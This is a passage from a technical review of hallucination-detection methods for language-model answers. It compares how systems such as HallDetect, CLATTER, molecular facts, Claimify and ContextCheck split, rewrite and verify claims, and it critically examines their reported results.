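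*CREDENCE* reports much larger effects. Its verifier is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to recognize entailment. Its own splitter checks that names, dates and numbers survive the split, and its instructions are to keep verbs such as "said" or "warned". The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Dataset | Unsplit | CREDENCE splitter | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
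| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

The two splitters differ by almost 22 points on CovidFact with the same verifier, so testing only one splitter is weak evidence about splitting in general. FActScore's prompt dropped "1,000" from "1,000 years" in one climate claim, and in another it turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of their belief. A verifier can judge an altered sub-claim correctly and still give the wrong answer about the original claim.

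The gain of nearly 26 points on SciFact may come partly from a greater readiness to reject claims, not only from better verdicts on small ones. The set has 64 true claims and 124 false ones, so a program that rejected everything would be right 66 percent of the time, well above the unsplit verifier's 54 percent. *CREDENCE* describes its aggregation rule in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule that rejects a claim if any part is refuted. Under the second rule, splitting would push verdicts toward "refuted", which is usually correct on this dataset. Some improvement is clearly real, since the split verifier's 80 percent is well above 66, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better verdicts.

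### Separate verdicts or a single chain of reasoning

Detector designers have responded to these problems in opposite ways. HallDetect, the system by Oukelmoun and colleagues, keeps splitting and checking strictly apart. A language model reads the answer, never the source, and copies out its claims word for word. A much smaller entailment model then compares each claim with the source. The source has been cut at five scales, from the whole document down to sixteenths, which gives up to 31 chunks. The score for a claim *c* is the best support in any chunk minus the strongest contradiction in any chunk:

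$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole answer. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores, so a single low score pulls the result down sharply. The observatory answer gives the reopening as 1955, so a chunk containing the sentence about 1952 should contradict it strongly enough to get the answer flagged. But a true claim can fail if one of the 31 chunks, read without its surroundings, seems to contradict it more strongly than any other chunk supports it. Checking an answer with ten claims requires up to 310 comparisons.

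As the aggregation arithmetic predicts, HallDetect caught most of the faulty texts in TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries, but raised many false alarms, as it did on the news summaries described earlier. Its recall was between 0.82 and 0.95, but almost four in five of its flags were wrong. Its best F1 there was 0.362, higher than any competing method that needs similar computing power but too low for practical use. On answers to biomedical questions, simpler methods sometimes matched or beat it. Oukelmoun and colleagues ran everything with compressed 2024 models on consumer hardware and did not compare HallDetect with specialized checkers such as MiniCheck. They argue for HallDetect because it needs little computing power, gives stable results across different splitting models, and records which claim failed against which passage.

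*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single prompt to have one model split the claim, search the source for evidence on each part, label each part as supported, contradicted or neutral (the source doesn't settle it), and combine the labels. The claim passes only if every part is supported. Because the model does all this in one chain of reasoning, it still has the original wording in its context when it judges the parts.

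Eliav and colleagues used three datasets to compare these instructions with a plain request for a verdict. With the instructions, four reasoning models gained an average of 3.8 points of accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, rose from 73.2 to 80.2 percent on claims from AI search engines. Four ordinary language models gained about half as much on average, but all four did worse on the dialogue summaries, where Qwen-Plus lost 7.2 points. Eliav and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason are better at following a long procedure.

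They then added the steps one at a time, using 100 examples from each dataset. The table shows the average accuracy across all eight models.

| Instructions | AI search claims | Long answers | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71.00 | 82.62 | 68.75 |
| Split the claim | 71.12 | 80.50 | 68.25 |
| Also use three labels | 73.12 | 79.50 | 72.25 |
| Also find evidence for each part | 74.50 | 83.12 | 71.62 |

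Splitting alone didn't help, and it lowered the score on long answers by two points. Results improved when the model also had to distinguish "contradicted" from "neutral" and point to evidence. In a hand-checked sample of 40 claims, DeepSeek-R1 handled the evidence correctly for 97 percent of the parts with the full instructions and 72 percent with the plain request. It also split each claim into only about three parts, compared with 4.5 from a dedicated splitter. As in the rumor experiment, small claims were of little use until the checker found the right evidence for each. This experiment didn't test the search for evidence without splitting, so it can't show how much the model needed the small claims to find that evidence.

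HallDetect and CLATTER have not been compared directly. Both papers use TofuEval, but one reports F1 for whole summaries and the other reports accuracy on individual claims. The two designs fail in different ways. HallDetect's verifier receives a copied claim with its pronouns unchanged and no context to show what they refer to. Lost references are therefore its main bottleneck, and other systems rewrite claims before checking them to avoid this problem. CLATTER avoids it within a claim, but uses many more tokens. It also receives one claim at a time, so a pronoun that refers to an earlier sentence of the answer can still be unclear.

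CLATTER also keeps the assumption that a claim means the same as its parts taken together. In the hand-checked sample, the two reasoning models followed the combining rule every time. If such a model detected that the observatory answer wrongly suggests a link between the fire and the closure, the instructions would let it flag the error only if it had already listed that link as one of the parts.

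## Rewriting claims so that each can be checked alone

After splitting a text into claims, many systems rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone before checking it, a step called decontextualization. Deciding how much context to add is difficult. Evidence about the wrong person or event can support a claim that has too little context, but adding too much can make a correct claim fail because of the added words.

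### What a rewritten sentence keeps

*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of this kind of rewriting. A reader must be able to interpret the new sentence without any other text, and it must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence was in its context. In one example, a Wikipedia article about Croatia at the football World Cup says "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewritten sentence replaces "Their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup", because the original doesn't name the competition.

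The second condition covers what a sentence states but not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the sentence about the 2018 final implies that it has not. Choi and colleagues deliberately allow the rewritten sentence to lose this implication. The false link between the fire and the closure in the observatory answer is also implied rather than stated, so the answer would pass the check even if every sentence were rewritten perfectly.

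Annotators were allowed to delete linking words such as "therefore" and "for instance", which make sense only after another sentence. They did so in 3.5 percent of the 200 examples that Choi and colleagues analyzed. This edit is harmless if the link is right, but it can remove an error if the link is wrong. In the Everest summary, "That's why" pointed to the wrong reason for the army's expedition. Deleting it would leave a correct sentence, and the verifier would not see the error.

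Other edits add material. Annotators could complete a partial name, specify an event with a phrase like "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival", or describe Charles Darwin as an English naturalist and biologist. Such descriptions were optional and meant to help readers, but each one adds a statement that a verifier must check against the evidence.

Annotators edited 60 percent of the 11,290 Wikipedia sentences in the training data and left 31 percent unchanged. They judged the other 9 percent impossible to rewrite with small edits, often because the sentence belonged to a story or depended heavily on several earlier sentences. This share would probably be higher in other kinds of text. Choi and colleagues left out plot summaries, and an early trial had shown that news and fiction were much harder to rewrite than encyclopedia articles.

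People also disagreed about what a sentence needs to stand alone. Hired annotators and experts judged whether a sentence needed edits, needed none or could not be rewritten. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.30 among the hired annotators and 0.51 among the experts. Two of the researchers also compared human and machine rewrites of 100 sentences. They judged 78.5 percent of the human rewrites sufficient and correct, compared with 67.5 percent of those by T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. The usual error in T5's rewrites was a missing edit.

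### Names are less than half of the problem

SAFE, a 2024 system for fact-checking chatbot answers, made rewriting a separate step. It splits an answer into facts using an extended version of FActScore's prompt. In a second prompt, it gives the model each fact with the answer it came from and has the model rewrite the fact so that it stands alone. SAFE then searches Google for evidence about the revised fact.

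In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how often this step leaves claims incomplete. They ran SAFE's extraction on answers that GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model had given to 14 real user prompts. Four annotators read all 451 resulting facts and found 12.7 percent of them incomplete. Of the incomplete facts, 6 percent had lost one side of a comparison, 38 percent had an ambiguous name or concept, and 51 percent had lost a condition. For example, one answer predicted a fall in the gold price if people stopped wanting gold jewelry. SAFE left out the condition and extracted a much bolder claim, "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more".

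The annotators also found an average of 1.24 relations of time or cause per answer that none of the extracted facts expressed. Rewriting the extracted facts cannot restore a relation that the splitter left out.

*VERIFACT* introduces a system that addresses both faults. Three language models look for incomplete facts and missing relations, and the system accepts every problem any of them reports. It then prompts a model to complete the incomplete facts and write new ones for the missing relations. A single model agreed poorly with the human annotators (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but together the three found 89 percent of the incomplete facts and 85 percent of the missing ones. The full system produced 19.2 percent fewer incomplete facts than the best competing method.

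Because the system accepts every report, it also revises many facts that were already complete. The researchers consider this harmless because a revised fact is still correct. But a correct addition can cause a false alarm if the source doesn't mention it.

Newer pipelines restore more than names. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tests fact-checkers on answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. To prepare the claims, a small Llama model replaces pronouns and partial names, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, and adds anything each claim presupposes. It then checks that the result can be verified.

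### Molecular facts

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim should include just enough context to identify what it is about. They call such a claim a molecular fact because it is larger than an atomic fact.

Their main example is an answer about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. It includes the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which is false of the footballer but true of another Ann Jansson. If a model replaces only the pronoun, the claim reads "Ann Jansson was a medallist", and it passes the check because the other Ann Jansson's page supports it. If the claim instead names "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer", that page should no longer count as support.

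A model could also add the footballer's date of birth and her club, Hammarby IF. This would identify her beyond doubt but make true claims about her harder to confirm. A match report might show that she played in a game but not give her date of birth. A strict verifier would then reject the true claim that she played, and a reviewer would look for an error in the wrong place.

Gunjal and Durrett turn these two risks into two criteria. The first, decontextuality, is the definition by Choi and colleagues, except that Gunjal and Durrett expect more detail when several people share a name. The second, minimality, decides between rewrites that all meet the first:

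$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Among the rewrites that preserve a claim's meaning, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. For a man called Jason Martin, "rugby player" is therefore better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will confirm it.

No program can count every document that supports a claim, so the formula can only guide the choice of details. It also doesn't help with false claims. No document should support any faithful rewrite of a false claim, so every rewrite scores zero. A designer has to assume that the details that work best for true claims also suit false ones.

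Gunjal and Durrett's method has two stages, both of which use GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024:

1. **Find the ambiguity.** The model names the main subject of the claim and lists any others it knows with the same name. It then chooses a type of detail that separates them. For David Heyman, a film producer who shares his name with a health official, it should choose occupation, because both men are British and nationality would not help. For Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it should report that no detail is needed.
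2. **Add the detail.** The model receives the claim, the type of detail and the full answer. It replaces pronouns and takes a short description from the answer, such as "the film producer".

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) objects that this method relies on the model's own knowledge and forces it to resolve every ambiguity, which could introduce errors. The objection applies mainly to the first stage, since the second takes its description from the answer. For example, if the model has information about only one Ann Jansson, it will treat her name as unambiguous and not add a description. The method also assumes that a claim has only one ambiguous name, so it could miss a second one.

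### How often the added words do harm

Gunjal and Durrett's first experiment measured the risk of adding too much to a claim. They took 812 claims from long ChatGPT answers and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the atomic facts twice, once with SAFE's prompt and once with a simple prompt that asks the model to replace pronouns and incomplete names and to include context about the subject.

The researchers then looked for rewritten claims that included another fact from the same answer. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album, and the answer stated separately that the album was a compilation. The researchers had a model write an article that supported the answer's other facts but left out the added one. The verifier, AlignScore, then checked both the original fact and the rewritten claim against the article. If the original passed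 and the rewritten version failed, the added words had changed the verdict.

This happened to 3.9 percent of all claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4 percent with the simple prompt. Some of these additions were necessary. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs the words "In the US", even though they rule out some evidence. Gunjal and Durrett read the cases and judged the addition unnecessary in 43.8 percent of them with SAFE's prompt and 72.5 percent with the simple prompt. Harmful additions therefore affected 1.7 percent of all claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6 percent with the simple prompt. At those rates, a biography with 35 atomic facts would have an average of 0.6 such claims with SAFE's prompt and 3.4 with the simple prompt.

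These rates measure exposure to the problem, because the articles were written to omit exactly the detail that the rewriting had added. A real article about the album would probably mention that it was a compilation, so the claim would pass. The experiment also did not include molecular facts, so it supports the idea that extra words can do harm but does not show that the two-stage method avoids that harm.

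### Claims about people who share a name

The second experiment tested the opposite risk, adding too little. It used 726 claims from the human-labeled part of AmbigBio, the collection of biographies of people who share names. AlignScore compared each claim with the Wikipedia page of every namesake. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, the support came from the right person's page.

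| Version of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple rewriting | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three kinds of rewriting improved accuracy. Simple rewriting did best overall, while molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, which are the ones a hallucination detector has to catch. The percentages imply that 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported, and that the verifier rejected 45 of these when they were rewritten as molecular facts and 39 after simple rewriting, a difference of only six claims.

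Even after the 116 unsupported claims were rewritten as molecular facts, the verifier, AlignScore, judged 71 of them to be supported by a page about someone else with the same name. This may be partly due to AlignScore itself, which had also done poorly in the tests of claim size. If it gives little weight to a phrase such as "the Swedish footballer", it can accept a claim based on a page about the wrong person, however clearly the rewritten claim identifies the right one.

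The errors on supported claims in this test show the trade-off between too little context and too much. For 16.2 percent of all claims, the atomic fact was true but matched the pages of several namesakes, so the verifier could not tell whom it concerned. Molecular facts, which are designed to be minimal, reduced this to 9.2 percent. But they also raised the share of false alarms in which a true claim matched no page from 1.8 to 4.8 percent of all claims, more than either of the other rewriting methods did.

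There is little evidence that molecular facts are more minimal. Gunjal and Durrett judged 25 claims by hand and found 52 percent of the molecular facts both clear and free of unnecessary content, compared with 24 percent for SAFE and 16 percent for simple rewriting. SAFE never added too much but left 76 percent of its claims ambiguous, while simple rewriting added too much to 56 percent. But with only 25 claims, each one accounts for four percentage points. Molecular facts were also almost as long as the simple rewrites, so any advantage comes from which details they contain, not their length.

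The three methods often produced different claims from the same fact, although the same model did all the rewriting. Simple rewriting and molecular facts agreed most often, but an automatic check found their claims equivalent in only 36 percent of cases. Annotators had disagreed in a similar way about Wikipedia sentences. The wording of a rewriting prompt therefore partly determines what the verifier checks, as does the choice of splitter.

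In a further test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gunjal and Durrett looked at the point where a biography moves from one person to another. All the earlier facts are about the first person, so a rewriter that relies on the preceding text can easily pick the wrong person. Accuracy fell sharply at this point for every method. Simple rewriting and SAFE did worse than leaving the atomic facts unchanged, while molecular facts beat SAFE by 3.5 points. A version also given Wikipedia descriptions of the people did much better than any automatic method. This suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing which namesakes exist, as Metropolitansky and Larson's objection would predict.

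Not all later researchers have adopted the molecular version. *DecMetrics* (2025), which proposes scores for how well a text is split into claims, cites both of Gunjal and Durrett's prompts but uses the simple one.

### Giving the verifier both versions

Once a model has added context to a claim, it is no longer obvious what the verifier should judge. Suppose that an answer about the Norrby Observatory gives its founding year as 1930 and then correctly states that it reopened in 1952. A rewriter might turn the second fact into this claim:

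> The Norrby Observatory, founded in 1930, reopened in 1952.

The source gives 1931 as the founding year, so a verifier should reject the whole claim, even though the fact being checked, the reopening, is correct. The error in the founding year would then count twice, once in its own claim and once in this one.

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) proposes giving the verifier both the short claim and the rewritten one. The verifier judges the short claim, "It reopened in 1952", and uses the rewritten version only to understand it. The wrong founding year should then affect only the claim about the founding.

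This reduces the need for minimality, since unnecessary context no longer has to be true for the claim to pass. It also makes the verifier's task harder, because the verifier must use the added words to identify the subject without treating them as part of the claim. For Ann Jansson, the verifier has to use the words "the Swedish footballer" to rule out the athlete's page. If it treats them as mere background, it could accept the athlete's medal and repeat the original mistake.

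The order of splitting and rewriting also matters. A program can split a sentence and then rewrite the pieces, rewrite the sentence and then split it, or do both in one prompt. If it splits last, it may break off the details that the rewrite added and treat them as separate claims. Wanner and colleagues compared ways of splitting, rewriting and verifying claims, and found that the choice affects the factuality score.

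It would be natural to read a higher score as a sign of a better method, on the assumption that rewriting had removed false alarms. But a score of this kind is only the share of claims that the verifier accepts. A careless verifier that accepts everything gives 100 percent. Suppose that six of ten claims are true, so that the correct score is 60 percent:

| Verifier's mistakes | Score | Wrong verdicts |
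|---|---|---|
| Rejects two true claims | 40% | 2 |
| Accepts two false claims | 80% | 2 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 60% | 4 |

The third verifier produces exactly the right score despite giving the most wrong verdicts. The list of claims can also change the score without any change in accuracy. If a rewriter adds the same true detail to many claims and a splitter turns each copy into a separate claim, a single fact is counted as several passes.

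Only human labels for the individual claims can distinguish between these possibilities. Without them, a difference between scores shows how sensitive the measure is, but not which method comes closest to the truth. Gunjal and Durrett used such labels in their test on AmbigBio, which could support this comparison. Existing labels for atomic facts would not be enough where the rewriting adds new claims.

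Rewriting a claim can also add information that the answer does not support. Metropolitansky and Larson tested four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, including their reconstruction of the *DNDSCORE* prompt that splits and rewrites in one step. GPT-4o judged that 89.1 percent of the claims from this prompt followed from the answer, compared with 96.6 percent for SAFE, 99.2 percent for VeriScore and 99.0 percent for Claimify, the researchers' own system. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' in 75 of 80 cases. Finding a claim true or false does not help assess the answer if the claim does not follow from it, and with about one claim in nine affected, such findings could distort a score considerably.

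### Whether the missing context changes the verdict

Claimify first removes content that nobody could verify, then has a model look for ambiguity in each remaining sentence. The ambiguity may be in a reference, such as "the policy" or "next year", or in the grammar, as when a sentence credits two companies with two achievements and could mean that each company achieved both or only one. The model uses the user's question and the nearby sentences to decide whether most readers would agree on an interpretation. If they would, it writes a clearer sentence, and another prompt splits this into claims. If not, Claimify leaves the sentence out.

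Leaving a sentence out avoids a guess, but any error in the sentence then goes unchecked, including errors in its clear parts. Between 2.4 and 5.4 percent of sentences were left out, depending on the model. Claimify also puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reviewer can see which parts of a claim came from the rewriting.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that a person cannot judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. Their example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim seems complete, but a verifier might find that Smith opposes health care regulations and reject the claim, even though it was true in its original context. By contrast, a claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida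 recount seems incomplete, but it can only refer to the U.S. Supreme Court.

Their test therefore measures whether missing context changes the outcome. For each claim, GPT-4o writes a second version with as much context as possible. The system searches for evidence for each version separately, and the model decides whether that evidence supports it. The system also checks whether the evidence for the original claim supports the fuller version. This catches cases where the verdict is right but the evidence is wrong. For example, a page about a building architect could support the claim that someone called Miller "has been described as an architect", when the sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy.

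The table gives the results with Google searches, as a percentage of each method's claims. "Combined prompt" is the one from *DNDSCORE*.

| Method | Supported only without the extra context | Supported only with it | Both supported, but by different evidence | No harmful difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 80.6 |
| Combined prompt | 7.1 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 78.4 |
| SAFE | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 78.2 |
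| VeriScore | 7.4 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 78.3 |

All the methods left some claims without enough context, and this problem was much larger than the differences between the methods. After rewriting, roughly one claim in eight still received a different verdict when the model added more context, and another 8 to 10 percent passed the check based on evidence that did not fit the full claim. Verdicts changed in both directions, so missing context caused both apparent misses and false alarms.

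Adding all the context to a claim would not solve the problem either. For 5 to 6 percent of claims, the search for the long version failed to find support, while the search for the short version found evidence that supported both versions. The table counts these cases as harmless because the short claim did better, but they are direct evidence for Gunjal and Durrett's view that a claim can contain too much.

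With Google, Claimify's lead over the others was small but too large to be due to chance. With Bing, its lead over VeriScore could have been due to chance. The step that detects ambiguity does not seem to explain the lead, because removing it barely changed the result (80.9 percent with Bing, against 80.5 percent for the full system). Some verdicts may also have changed because two wordings of a claim can bring up different pages in a search. The test compares two automatic verdicts, so it measures how stable a verdict is, not whether it is correct.

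Missing context is especially hard to detect when a sentence contains no ambiguous words. Nobody can check the claim that unemployment fell in California, for example, without knowing the period. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that Claimify may accept such a sentence. Rejecting every sentence without a date would leave too little to check, because many texts rarely give dates.

### Replacing only the pronouns

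The smallest form of rewriting replaces only pronouns. *Enoki*, from September 2026, tests this as an optional step. The system extracts facts from one sentence at a time, so a verifier given "He served as president" cannot tell who "he" is. A coreference program called FastCoref can first replace each pronoun with the name it refers to. The comparison used the version that extracts facts with fixed grammatical rules.

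| Dataset | What the score measures | Pronouns unchanged | Pronouns replaced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Marking the wrong words (F1) | 27.87 | 30.92 | +3.05 |
| MuSHROOM | Marking the wrong words (F1) | 49.18 | 49.43 | +0.25 |
| PsiloQA | Marking the wrong words (F1) | 65.73 | 65.50 | −0.23 |
| HalluEntity | Ranking wrong entities and phrases (AUC-ROC) | 76.41 | 75.83 | −0.58 |
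| ANAH, 250 examples | Finding wrong sentences (F1) | 63.78 | 64.98 | +1.20 |
| RAGTruth, 250 examples | Finding wrong sentences (F1) | 63.45 | 65.00 | +1.55 |

Rewriting helped on RAGTruth and ANAH, where the wrong statements often depend on a reference to an earlier sentence. On HalluEntity and PsiloQA, more sentences already name their subject, so there was less to gain, and the program sometimes inserted the wrong name. The losses are small enough that they may be noise. The gain of 3.05 and the loss of 0.58 come from different measures, so they cannot be compared directly.

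The researchers leave the step switched off by default. Its benefit depends on how often answers use pronouns that refer back to earlier sentences, so a designer could make the same comparison on a sample of the answers that the detector will receive. A wrong substitution is harder to recover from than an unclear pronoun. Once the program replaces "he" with the wrong man's name, the claim looks complete and gives the verifier no sign of the error. If the verifier instead saw the original sentence with the ones before it, the program would not have to choose a name in advance.

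## Checking each sentence with the preceding sentences in view

Yin and colleagues built ContextCheck, a verifier that judges one sentence of an answer at a time. Its input also includes the source document and all the preceding sentences of the answer, so it can work out what a pronoun refers to as part of the check instead of relying on a rewritten claim.

ContextCheck's main example is an answer about two new phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite. The answer names both phones, recommends "the former" for photography because of its sensor, and then adds, "Its body is made of titanium." According to the product specifications, the Stellar Pro has a titanium body and the Orbit Lite has an aluminum one. A verifier given only the last sentence cannot determine which phone it describes. ContextCheck can trace "its" to "the former" and then to the Stellar Pro, and find that the specifications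 support the claim.

The prompt allows the verifier to use earlier sentences only to understand the target sentence, never as evidence for it. Without this rule, one unsupported claim in an answer could serve as proof of the next. The verifier then decides whether the source supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The last two verdicts are both scored as hallucination.

Yin and colleagues trained two versions of ContextCheck based on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. ContextCheck-Direct outputs only a verdict. ContextCheck-CoT (for "chain of thought") first writes down what any unclear words refer to, plans its checks and quotes the evidence, all of which a reviewer can inspect.

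### How the training and test data were made

Most of the 96,000 training examples do not require any context:

| Origin | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Training set of ClearCheck, an earlier verifier | 82,000 | Single sentences that make sense alone |
| RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with human labels | 8,000 | Answers in which at least one sentence depends on an earlier one |
| MediaSum and MeetingBank | 6,000 | Context-dependent sentences from summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings |

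For the last group, six language models summarized the transcripts. Their prompts asked for pronouns and linking phrases, so the summaries probably contain more unclear references than ordinary ones. GPT-4.1 then picked out the context-dependent sentences. In one example in its instructions, the source describes two doctors, so a sentence beginning with "He" needs the sentence before it. In another, the source mentions only one blood trace, so "the trace" is clear without the rest of the answer. By this standard, "It reopened in 1952" would probably not count as context-dependent in an answer about the Norrby Observatory, because the source page describes only one observatory.

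GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each selected sentence, and Yin and colleagues kept only the sentences on which all three agreed. (An appendix to their paper describes a majority vote instead.) They built two test sets, Context_MediaSum and Context_MeetingBank, from other transcripts in the same way, except that they added GPT-5 and required all four models to agree. Three people labeled 120 of the test sentences, half of them hallucinations, and their majority label matched the models' label on 118.

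The labels therefore seem reliable, but requiring agreement removes the sentences on which strong models disagree, so the remaining ones are probably easier than a typical sample. GPT-4.1's score on these tests is also not independent of the labels, since any sentence it labeled differently from the other models was dropped. A third test, Context_RAGTruth, avoids both problems by using human labels.

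### Large gains on some tests and small ones on others

The table gives macro F1 as a percentage. MiniCheck (a later version with 7 billion parameters), ClearCheck and Reasoning-CV check each sentence on its own. HallOumi, an open model from Oumi (2025), processes the whole answer in one pass and gives a verdict on every sentence. LettuceDetect is a smaller model that marks unsupported words. Yin and colleagues took 629 context-dependent examples from MedHallu, a medical dataset.

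| Verifier | Context_MediaSum | Context_MeetingBank | Context_RAGTruth | MedHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-CV | 67.3 | 66.8 | 74.6 | 51.8 |
| ClearCheck | 68.6 | 61.7 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
| MiniCheck | 78.3 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| LettuceDetect | 50.1 | 46.1 | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| HallOumi | 80.1 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 66.1 |
| ContextCheck-CoT | 88.0 | 88.5 | 80.2 | 90.8 |
| ContextCheck-Direct | 91.4 | 92.2 | 83.6 | 91.4 |
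| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 89.9 | 85.1 | 96.9 |

ContextCheck-Direct beats the best of the other small verifiers by 11 to 13 points on the two tests labeled by models, but by only 4 points on the one labeled by humans. On 14 older benchmarks of single sentences, ContextCheck-CoT averages 73.5, barely above ClearCheck's 72.8. A version trained only on the corrected ClearCheck examples reached 73.3, so learning to use context made the model neither better nor worse at checking ordinary claims.

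Writing out the reasoning lowered the scores on all four tests in the table, but it did help with arithmetic. One claim gave a company's net change in cash for 2016, a number that does not appear in the source. ContextCheck-CoT added up three figures from a table and correctly accepted the claim, while ContextCheck-Direct and four other verifiers rejected it.

### Requiring two correct verdicts

A verifier can be right about an unclear sentence by luck. To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, Yin and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each test sentence so that it named everything it referred to. A verifier gets credit only if it judges both versions correctly:

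$$\text{credit} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{original}} = y] \times \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{rewritten}} = y]$$

Here *y* is the correct label and the two ŷ terms are the verifier's verdicts. A verifier that tossed a coin for each verdict would judge half of the original sentences correctly but get credit for only a quarter. Yin and colleagues call the result the debiased score, and the table above uses it.

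One test summary describes how New York and New Jersey responded to the coronavirus. It then claims that "these state-level responses" reflected the growing urgency of the crisis, and that health workers "across both states" reported shortages. The source reports shortages nationwide and does not link the responses to urgency, so the correct label is "not attributable". ClearCheck gave the original sentence this label, but accepted the claim when GPT-5 replaced the vague phrases with the states' names. The ordinary score would count the first verdict as a success, but the debiased score does not.

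The method depends on the two versions having the same meaning, but they sometimes differ. One original sentence says that "this initiative" is part of a broader effort to create a vibrant community space, including housing and amenities. The rewritten version names the initiative as the Lincoln Park Landscaping Project, but also adds its grant of up to $981,280 and leaves out the vibrant community space. Reasoning-CV rejected the original sentence and accepted the rewritten one. Yin and colleagues attribute the different verdict to the clearer reference, but the rewrite had also changed the claim. They checked only a sample of the rewritten sentences by hand.

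### How much the context contributes

The rewritten sentences also help test why the other verifiers did badly. If unclear references were their main problem, the verifiers should improve once GPT-5 has made every reference explicit. This table gives ordinary macro F1 scores, which don't require two correct verdicts.

| Verifier | MediaSum, original | MediaSum, rewritten | MeetingBank, original | MeetingBank, rewritten |
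|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-CV | 76.4 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| ClearCheck | 73.4 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 68.0 |
| MiniCheck | 81.8 | 82.2 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| HallOumi | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| ContextCheck-Direct | 92.5 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 93.5 |

Only MiniCheck improved noticeably, and only on MeetingBank. Even with clear sentences, it remained 17 points behind ContextCheck-Direct there, so most of the gap must be caused by something other than unclear sentences.

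Yin and colleagues draw a different conclusion, partly because of what appears to be a mistake. They report that ClearCheck scored 79.8 on the rewritten MeetingBank sentences, and compare this with its debiased score of 61.7 as evidence that it relies heavily on rewriting. In their chart, however, 79.8 is HallOumi's score and ClearCheck's is 68.0. Using the chart's figure, the drop is about 6 points instead of 18. Part of this smaller drop comes from the stricter scoring, since ClearCheck scored 68.4 on the original sentences under the ordinary rule.

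*MiniCheck* had reported a similar result in 2024. GPT-4 rewrote sentences from seven datasets so that they could stand alone, which changed 11 to 57 percent of the claims, depending on the dataset. None of the eight verifiers improved on average, and some lost more than a point. *MiniCheck* suggests that a verifier can often guess what a sentence refers to, especially when the source is already about the right subject. It still recommends rewriting for systems that have to search for their evidence, because a search for "it reopened in 1952" is unlikely to find the right page.

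Yin and colleagues tested the effect of context more directly by removing the earlier sentences from both training and testing. ContextCheck-Direct's score on Context_MeetingBank fell from 92.2 to 88.6. That is a difference of only eight or nine of the test's 233 sentences, but scores also fell on the other two context tests. On Context_MediaSum, for example, ContextCheck-CoT dropped from 88.0 to 83.7.

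Context therefore accounts for under a third of ContextCheck-Direct's 12.5-point lead over HallOumi on Context_MeetingBank, and a little over half of ContextCheck-CoT's smaller lead on Context_MediaSum. It accounts for an even smaller share of the lead over verifiers that read isolated sentences. On Context_MeetingBank, the version without context beats MiniCheck by 17 points, although both read one sentence at a time.

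The kinds of error in the test may explain how a verifier can score 88.6 on sentences chosen because they are unclear on their own. Nearly a third of the hallucinations in Context_MeetingBank are invented mechanisms or motives, and another 14 percent are added value judgments. If a source contains no praise for anything, a verifier can reject "This decision was a wise and fair move" without knowing which decision the sentence refers to.

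### The likely role of the training data

The 6,000 training examples from interviews and meetings come from the same collections as the two tests where ContextCheck leads by the most. The same models wrote the summaries in both, and three of the four models that labeled the tests also labeled the training examples. The other small verifiers were not trained on such examples. ContextCheck may have learned which errors are common in these summaries and how strict the labels are.

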